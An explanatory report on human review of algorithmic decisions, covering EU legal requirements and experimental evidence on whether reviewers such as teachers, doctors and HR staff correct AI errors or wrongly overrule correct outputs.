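# Human review of algorithmic decisions: its effects on accuracy, contestability and trust

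## What is human review of algorithmic decisions meant to achieve?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks an algorithm's conclusion about a particular case and can, at least formally, change it. The check can come before the decision takes effect or afterwards, on appeal. The algorithm may be a machine-learning model that reads scans or a simple set of rules that flags suspicious benefit claims. Hospitals, welfare agencies, employers and courts all use some form of human review, and the law often requires it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty government policies require some human involvement.

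In *Human oversight of AI*, published in In-Mind, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux describe two imaginary hospitals in the same town. Both are short of staff and rely on an AI tool, "DocBot", to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica automates the plans completely, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and may adapt them. Most people would probably rather be a patient at BetterTogether, but what do its patients gain from the doctors' review?

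Patients might gain a doctor who catches DocBot's mistakes, someone to argue with who can change the plan if they turn out to be right, and a good reason to trust the hospital. Review can provide one of these without the others, though people tend to treat them as a single benefit. For example, a doctor could fix bad plans that patients never get to question, and patients could feel reassured by a doctor who signs every plan without reading it.

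### Fewer errors, contestability and justified trust

One aim of human review is to reduce errors. Langer, Baum and Laux suppose that a system called DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and that doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Out of 100 patients, DocBot gets ten wrong. If the reviewing doctor corrects five of those, her correction rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that she fixes) is 50%. But she also reviews the 90 correct diagnoses. If she changes nine of them to wrong ones, a false override rate of 10%, her patients end up with 14 wrong diagnoses, compared with ten without her review. Her review reduces errors only if she changes fewer than five correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

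More generally, if the system is right with probability *a*, the correction rate is *c* and the false override rate is *f*, review reduces errors only when *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *f* × *a*. The better the system, the harder this gets. With a 50% correction rate, the doctor can afford a false override rate of about 5.6% when DocBot is 90% accurate, and only about 0.5% when it is 99% accurate. (This counts all errors as equally bad, which in a hospital they aren't.)

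Both rates need to be measured on cases where the right answer is known. A count of overrides (a reviewer's departures from the system's output) is not very informative, because it combines overrides that corrected an error with those that introduced one. Comparisons from real systems also need care. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, which is still a poor result for a check on fraud accusations. Review may not account for the whole difference between the two figures, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest to begin with.

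Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Accuracy experiments mostly can't measure this, because nobody in them appeals. Assessing it requires evidence on whether people find out about the decision and the grounds for it, whether they reach a reviewer who has the power to change it, and how often wrong decisions are then reversed. Even a fair reviewer can do little for people who don't know there is a decision to appeal. In Michigan, MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't monitor, and when no answer came, the agency began to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

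Trust is easier to measure badly than accuracy or contestability. A survey in which patients prefer BetterTogether shows that they trust it more, but not whether that trust is warranted. Trust is unwarranted if it exceeds what DocBot and its reviewers deliver. Langer, Baum and Laux describe how this could happen: a doctor's approval doesn't by itself make a diagnosis more accurate, the doctor may be no more able than the patient to explain DocBot's reasoning, and she may have no authority to change the plan. Patients who assume otherwise would be better off trusting the hospital less.

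### Before the decision, after it, or over the whole system

BetterTogether's doctors review plans before they take effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that oversight can matter most at this stage, because the person can still step in before any harm occurs. The drawback is that somebody has to look at every case, including the great majority where nothing is wrong.

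Review on appeal takes less work, since the reviewer sees only the cases that people dispute. She may also learn facts the algorithm didn't have, because the person affected can tell her. But by then the benefit may have stopped or the job may have gone to someone else, and people who don't appeal get no review.

Monitoring means watching how a system performs across many cases, perhaps through error statistics or audits, without checking any particular decision. In the usual terms, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and intervene in exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and look at aggregate performance. Work over the loop scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. It isn't human review in the sense used here, but it can expose patterns that a doctor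 looking at one patient at a time would struggle to notice, such as a tool that does worse for one ethnic group. Someone on the loop monitors the system but also reviews any flagged case they open and decide.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A shopper who would add up a handwritten bill but never checks a supermarket receipt shows a mild form of it, even though the receipt may well be correct. The bias does harm only when the machine makes a mistake.

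Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav into a dead end despite a warning sign. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, as when someone ignores a correct forecast of rain and leaves their umbrella at home because the sky looks clear. The doctor in the DocBot example made both mistakes, accepting five wrong diagnoses and overriding nine correct ones.

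Safeguards usually target overreliance, but they can easily increase underreliance. A reviewer whose manager tells her to be sceptical will probably override the system more often, but not necessarily in the right cases. Researchers call the remedy trust calibration, which *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) describes as understanding a system's limits well enough to know when to trust it. This is a sensible goal, but a difficult one for a reviewer who is, on average, less accurate than the system she is checking.

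### Nine jobs for the human

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person in an algorithmic decision. Crootof and colleagues give nine examples of roles that a policymaker might want that person to fill. One person often fills several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because her patient refuses them |
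| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge, and no program, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome, legally or morally | A physician takes responsibility for a decision that software informed |
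| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | An employee ticks a box on a form |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in work | A trucker stays on in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

These jobs require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all. A rule that requires only "a human" therefore doesn't specify what the reviewer is meant to achieve or which powers they need, so nobody can later test whether they succeeded.

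One aim of human review is to protect dignity. Some European legal scholars hold that a machine's decision about something important in your life treats you as an object, a bundle of data. In the strong version of this view, a human decision-maker makes things better simply by being human. Evidence about error rates can't refute this, because it isn't a claim about errors. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a judge might deserve a central place in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better (an "immense if", they add). They also note that the law professor Tal Zarsky has called the stark version of the argument "neo-Luddite". They find a weaker version more palatable, in which a human helps by doing something, such as listening to circumstances the system ignored or giving the person a way to object. Evidence can test whether reviewers do these things, and a reviewer who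 rubber-stamps decisions does not.

It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a final decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it, but organisations can also blame people who have none of these. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", and Elish's related term "moral crumple zone" describes a human who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, after a confusing touchscreen system let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The US Navy found the captain at fault and charged him, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) urges lawmakers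 to avoid "scapegoating" reviewers for failures that are often outside their control.

The roles can also conflict. Having doctors review decisions to protect doctors' jobs is bad for patients if the doctors introduce more errors than they remove. Few professions will defend their role by saying that it protects their jobs. They will say that they catch mistakes, and this is worth checking because it may be true.

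### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated unless it has meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the authority, competence, time and information to change the outcome. Courts and regulators have had to work out which kinds of review qualify.

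The article may change. The campaign group EDRi regards it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objected to a proposal that would move away from that form. An early compromise draft in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times.

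Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes another route. It concerns "high-risk" systems, and its text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
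- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 mostly concerns errors and harm, while Article 22 gives the individual a way to object. The item on automation bias is the oddest of the five, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead of mandating awareness of it. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

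None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, public benefits and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably cover DocBot, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that starts using a fraud detector in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

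## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions more accurate?

The AI Act's oversight rules are based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will improve its decisions. Whether a reviewer does so depends on how accurate the system already is, what share of its errors she corrects and what share of its correct outputs she wrongly changes.

### How good does the reviewer have to be?

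With *a*, *c* and *f* standing, as before, for the system's accuracy, the reviewer's correction rate and her false override rate, accuracy after review combines the correct outputs that she leaves alone with the wrong ones that she fixes:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if *c* is greater than *f* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects (her correction rate), and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes (her false override rate). The fraction *a*/(1 − *a*) is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. For a system that is 90% accurate, it equals nine, so the reviewer's correction rate must be more than nine times her false override rate.

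Suppose a welfare agency's system decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 of them right. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions. She fixes 40 claims but spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. This happens even though she leaves 95% of the correct decisions alone, because correct decisions outnumber errors nine to one. A colleague who approved all 1,000 decisions without opening a file would leave accuracy at 90%, half a percentage point higher than hers.

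If she keeps correcting 40% of the errors, these are the false override rates at which her corrections and her mistakes cancel out for systems of different accuracy:

| System's accuracy | Correct outputs per wrong one | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A system that is 99% accurate makes ten mistakes in 1,000 claims. If a human reviewer corrects four of them but wrongly changes four of the 990 correct decisions, accuracy stays at 99%.

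In yes-or-no decisions, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. If the system is 90% accurate, a reviewer who overrides it at random will be right only one time in ten. Replacing every output with her own judgment helps only if she is more accurate than the system. If she gets 80% of cases right, accuracy falls to 80%. To improve on the system, she needs to know when to disagree with it, which is a different skill from being good at the job.

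The comparison so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 40 mistakes that the welfare reviewer fixed were wrongful refusals, which would have left people without money for rent, and the 45 she created were overpayments that the agency can recover later. Her review lowered accuracy but was probably still worth having. It reduces total harm if the average refusal is more than 1.125 times as harmful as the average overpayment. A reviewer can also raise accuracy but increase total harm by correcting many trivial errors and introducing a few terrible ones. To know whether its review is worthwhile, an organisation therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and it can't settle that with statistics alone.

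### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Few experiments report correction rates and false override rates separately. Most compare the overall scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, they put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much scores typically vary), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of zero means no difference. By convention, about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

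The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

Most of those experiments used older AI that sorted things into categories. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for new experiments and extract the numbers, and the analysis reruns automatically as papers appear. Its 420 papers barely overlap with the earlier set. Augmentation was again positive, at *g* = 0.53 across 1,955 measured effects. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Synergy was again negative, at *g* = −0.35 across 171 effects.

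The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI by itself. Its direction does seem robust, since the estimate shrank but stayed negative, at −0.20, when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments. The augmentation figure may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. It is also uncertain whether AI agents can be trusted to do a meta-analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, as did an AI model from a different company, which found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check, which seems a fair description.

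The variation between experiments is a bigger problem for applying these averages. The statistic *I*² estimates what share of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. In the 2026 analysis, it was 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. The combination beat both partners in some experiments and did far worse than average in others, so an average of −0.35 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or benefits office.

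### Who was better to begin with?

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task explains much of the variation. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

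For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed at least four more correct AI answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. For every 100 birds, the AI made 27 mistakes and the final decisions contained ten. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes (63%), and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones. To explain the pattern, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

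Organisations usually bring in an algorithm because they believe it makes more accurate decisions than their staff. If they are right, their staff are less likely to improve its decisions by reviewing them.

Review can make a system more accurate even when the synergy score is negative. Synergy compares the combination with the better of the two partners, whereas a reviewer's effect is the difference between the system's accuracy with her and without her. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and a reviewer alone would be right 90% of the time. If they reach 85% together, synergy is negative, but review has raised the system's accuracy by 15 points. The two comparisons are the same only when the system is the stronger partner, so the figure of −0.54 is better evidence of review's effect than the overall average.

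The kind of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, which could be chance). Human review nearly always involves choosing between fixed options. The 2026 analysis also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers warn that the difference might reflect other features of those experiments, but it is one reason to consider selective review, in which people see only some of the cases.

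### How far do advice experiments resemble review?

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This closely resembles review, but it differs in ways that could make review either more or less accurate than these systems.

In an experiment, participants have to enter an answer for every case, so agreeing with the AI takes about as much effort as disagreeing. In real review, the system's decision often stands unless the reviewer overrides it, which can require writing a justification or calling a supervisor. Real reviewers therefore probably override less often than participants in experiments. That would lower both their correction rate and their false override rate, and it is hard to say which would fall more.

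AI errors are also much more common in many experiments than in a good working system. People get regular practice at disagreeing with an AI that is wrong on 27% of cases. A caseworker whose system is wrong on 1% of cases might check a hundred files to find one mistake, and may have stopped checking carefully by then.

However, experiments may underestimate what human reviewers can do, because they often give the person and the AI exactly the same information. A real reviewer may know something the system doesn't, such as what the claimant said on the phone yesterday, and so have a reason to disagree that most participants never get. In addition, many participants are crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, and the 2026 analysis found that they tended to benefit less from AI than other people did.

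The 2026 analysis covers speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. An AI can augment people by helping them write faster, but that doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes. The most useful experiments for judging human review are those in which professionals look at a finished output and say what they would change.

### Teachers and the harsh mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work that had already been given a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The work came with a list of five answer elements, each labelled correct or incorrect, so the teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct,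 so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. Half of the teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI grading system. Everything else was the same. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks ended up an average of 1.59 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 points for teachers who thought a colleague had given it. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other factors, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 points, which gives their headline figure of 22%.

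When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair mark when the lenient mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 points when it was labelled as an AI's. These figures alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the AI label had a significantly larger effect for harsh marks.

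The original mark was wrong by three points. Although the page all but gave them the right answer, teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was harsh and less than 40% when it was lenient, whether the mark was attributed to AI or to a colleague. They corrected the colleague's mark almost as little as the AI's, so most of the failure to correct has nothing to do with the AI label. It looks more like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Some teachers may also have disagreed that each answer was worth two points, although the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by one.

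Megalokonomou explained why teachers defer to a harsh AI in particular in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities after marking the work. The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks, meaning that teachers who considered the grader able left more of its penalty in place. But teachers on average rated the AI's ability *below* the colleague's, even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Because the ratings came after the decision, some teachers may also have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

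The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among the others. This matters for a school that plans to put its keenest user of AI in charge of checking it. But the margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, including age, so it would be premature to choose reviewers by age.

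Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it measured only whether teachers corrected errors. It couldn't measure a benefit of deferring to AI, which is that teachers leave more of its correct marks alone. The task was also much easier than real marking. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones. That seems right, but they also acknowledge that real ambiguity could prompt teachers to think harder for themselves.

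### Overruling a system that is right

Teachers who leave a wrong mark in place are relying too much on the system. They can also reduce accuracy by overruling it when it is right, and this is the more dangerous mistake when the system is very accurate.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short written statements were true. The statements were about events that someone might lie about to an insurer, such as car accidents and hospital stays. With each statement, participants saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict and its confidence level. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate, barely better than chance, for others, and the researchers told each participant which figure applied. Participants then rated each statement on a sliding scale from certain lie to certain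 truth.

The researchers scored both the people and the detectors by "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores are not percentages of correct answers. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, much better than the 0.76 scored by people who saw its verdicts. People who saw the poor detector's verdicts scored 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

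Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the verdict an average of 19 points towards honesty when the detector classified someone as lying, but only 5 points towards lying when it classified someone as honest. They also moved further from the detector's verdict the more confident it was. Some of this second effect may be an artefact of the scale, because a person who ignored the detector and left every slider near the middle would also end up furthest from its most confident verdicts. The drop in AUC is harder to explain as an artefact, because AUC depends on how people rank the statements and not on how extreme their ratings are.

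Participants may have had good reason to depart from the AI's judgments. Loconte and colleagues point out that falsely accusing someone of lying does social harm, and someone who thinks a false accusation is much worse than an undetected lie might reasonably demand more evidence than the detector offers. The experiment didn't specify any consequences, so we can't tell whether participants reasoned this way. There is also some evidence for overconfidence. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from it further, yet studies have repeatedly found that people without special tools detect lies at about chance level.

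*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard might, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The average participant improved with the system's help but remained less accurate than the system alone, though 46% did at least as well as the system. People who trusted it improved more than people who didn't, even though they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. Trust makes reviewers less likely to correct a system's errors but also less likely to overturn its correct decisions, and the second effect matters far more when the system is nearly always right. A later experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), also found that people with a system's help were less accurate than the system alone,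 and attributes this to their missing its rare errors and overturning some of its correct decisions.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it, to describe what people do to highly reliable systems. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey. For decades, researchers worried mainly about people going along with a machine's errors. The article argues that as systems improve, the more pressing worry is people disagreeing with a machine that is right.

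The article gives several reasons why people do this. They underestimate how accurate these systems are, even when shown the statistics. They tend to dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. According to the article, the most important reason is that the person responsible for the decision wants to contribute something, and simply approving the machine's output feels wrong. The article cites experiments for the first two reasons but none for the third, although the third applies most directly to someone whose job is to review. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives the third reason some indirect support. It found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its recommendations, although the adjustments make the results less accurate.

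A preference for human advice can't fully explain the results either, because the Greek teachers preferred the algorithm's advice when the mark was harsh. They resisted the algorithm least when its judgment was harsh, whereas people in the lie detection experiment resisted it most. The reason for this difference isn't clear, but perhaps calling someone a liar feels like a personal accusation, while giving a low mark looks like having high standards. It would be rash to assume, before testing, which way the reviewers of a new system will lean.

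### Can people tell when to disagree?

Reviewers could in principle avoid both kinds of mistake by being sceptical of bad systems and deferential to good ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals do this when the concern is discrimination. The study recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and asked each to choose between the two applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

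Some professionals chose without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic AI's grades that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed both systems equally little. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow the AI as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

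The professionals often overrode the system but still absorbed some of its bias. When they chose alone, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Italian applicants also fared worse with the generic AI. The professionals rejected a good deal of useful advice as well, so a high override rate does not guarantee that reviewers override the right recommendations.

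In the researchers' checks, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91–92% against 85%. (They didn't test either system on fresh data, so both figures may be too high.) A professional who cared only about her pay would have had no reason to reject the generic AI, even though it was discriminatory. If an organisation wants its reviewers to put fairness ahead of accuracy, it has to tell them so, and several participants asked for such guidance in interviews afterwards. Participants also said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines.

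They also complained that they got no feedback on whether the final decisions had been right. An older experiment suggests that such feedback can backfire. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 members of the public to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant made 40 predictions. Most of them saw the prediction of a statistical risk tool, which was about as accurate for defendants as the tools US courts use.

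Participants scored better the closer their predicted probabilities came to what actually happened, up to a maximum of 1:

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

This is the usual pattern of augmentation without synergy: people did better with the tool than without it, but no better than the tool alone. People also had little to contribute to the predictions about defendants. Answering "50%" every time would have scored exactly 0.750, the same as people alone. About a third of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, better than people who had the tool's help.

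Green and Chen also found that participants generally didn't know how well they or the tool were doing. In every version of the experiment, more confident people made no better predictions, and people rated the tool no more highly when it had performed better on their cases. When the tool's prediction was good, people relied on it more in only one of the ten combinations of task and presentation, and relied on it less in three. When the standard version of the tool rated a defendant as riskier than people otherwise would have, it raised their predictions of risk far more if the defendant was black than if he was white. More recently, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), only six of 48 participants reported noticing that an AI was becoming less reliable.

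In one version of their experiment, Green and Chen told participants the outcome after each prediction. Participants' scores fell, and their predictions about defendants were no better than those made without the tool. This is probably because each outcome is all or nothing. A defendant with a 30% risk of missing court either turns up or doesn't, and after seeing the outcome of their first case, many participants began answering 0% or 100% more often. A reviewer who learns the outcomes of her cases one at a time could easily make the same mistake. She might learn more from her error rates over many cases, but Green and Chen didn't test that.

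People did best when they made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. They scored 0.782 on defendants and 0.813 on borrowers, which was still worse than the tool alone. Even their first guesses were better than those of people who never saw the tool, apparently because they had learned something about the task from its earlier predictions.

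## Do doctors catch the errors of medical AI?

In three experiments that showed doctors wrong AI output, they caught very roughly 40% to 60% of the errors, even though they train for years, often know things about a patient that the software doesn't, and are used to second opinions. In one of these experiments, they had caught far more errors when they worked without the AI. Doctors also reject a good deal of correct AI advice, which some researchers consider the bigger problem.

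### Planted errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded the answers, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

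Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the researchers report an effect of 14.0 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7 that includes the raw gap. The larger figure is an adjusted difference, a statistical model's estimate of the gap after allowing for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily end up with slightly stronger doctors by chance, and adjustment is a way to correct for such imbalances.

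Both figures understate the harm done by each error, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones, 23 points lower. The doctors' top-ranked diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. Under the same assumption, this implies that it was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

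That 62% is a rough estimate of the doctors' correction rate. The 9.5% of cases they got wrong despite error-free advice can serve as an estimate of their false override rate. By the accuracy condition in the previous section, doctors with these two rates would improve an AI that is less than about 87% accurate and make a more accurate one worse. This threshold is only a rough figure, because it comes from 44 doctors, some of whom may have ignored the advice altogether, and from an AI that was wrong unusually often.

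The 20 hours of training wasn't enough, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no group of untrained doctors for comparison.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same damage?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the scores reflect the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor misled by a mistaken referral letter would also do worse, and automation bias would not be the cause.

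The trial can't settle this, because all the advice came from an AI. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If the stated source made no difference, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. A further group with no advice would show how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with none, which the trial in Pakistan didn't measure either.

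An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), compared advice labelled as an AI's with advice labelled as an experienced human's. Radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays together with a diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. They often failed to reject the wrong advice under either label, and those with less expertise in reading X-rays were more easily misled. This supports the reply, although the Greek teachers in the previous section deferred somewhat more to a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it.

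In practice, though, advice from an AI can reach a doctor differently. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a summary of the X-ray experiment, the researchers point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and then discuss it. A doctor who sees the machine's answer first may go looking for evidence that confirms it. (They also thought automated systems would be harder to argue with, which is less true now that the system may be a chatbot.)

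The same number of errors gets past a hospital's doctors whether they defer to AI in particular or to advice of any kind. The dispute matters more for the choice of remedy. If doctors are too ready to accept any advice, a course on the limits of AI addresses only part of the problem.

### Cancers that doctors found until they had help

A small study of mammograms compared reading with and without AI, which the trial in Pakistan did not do. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the study in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

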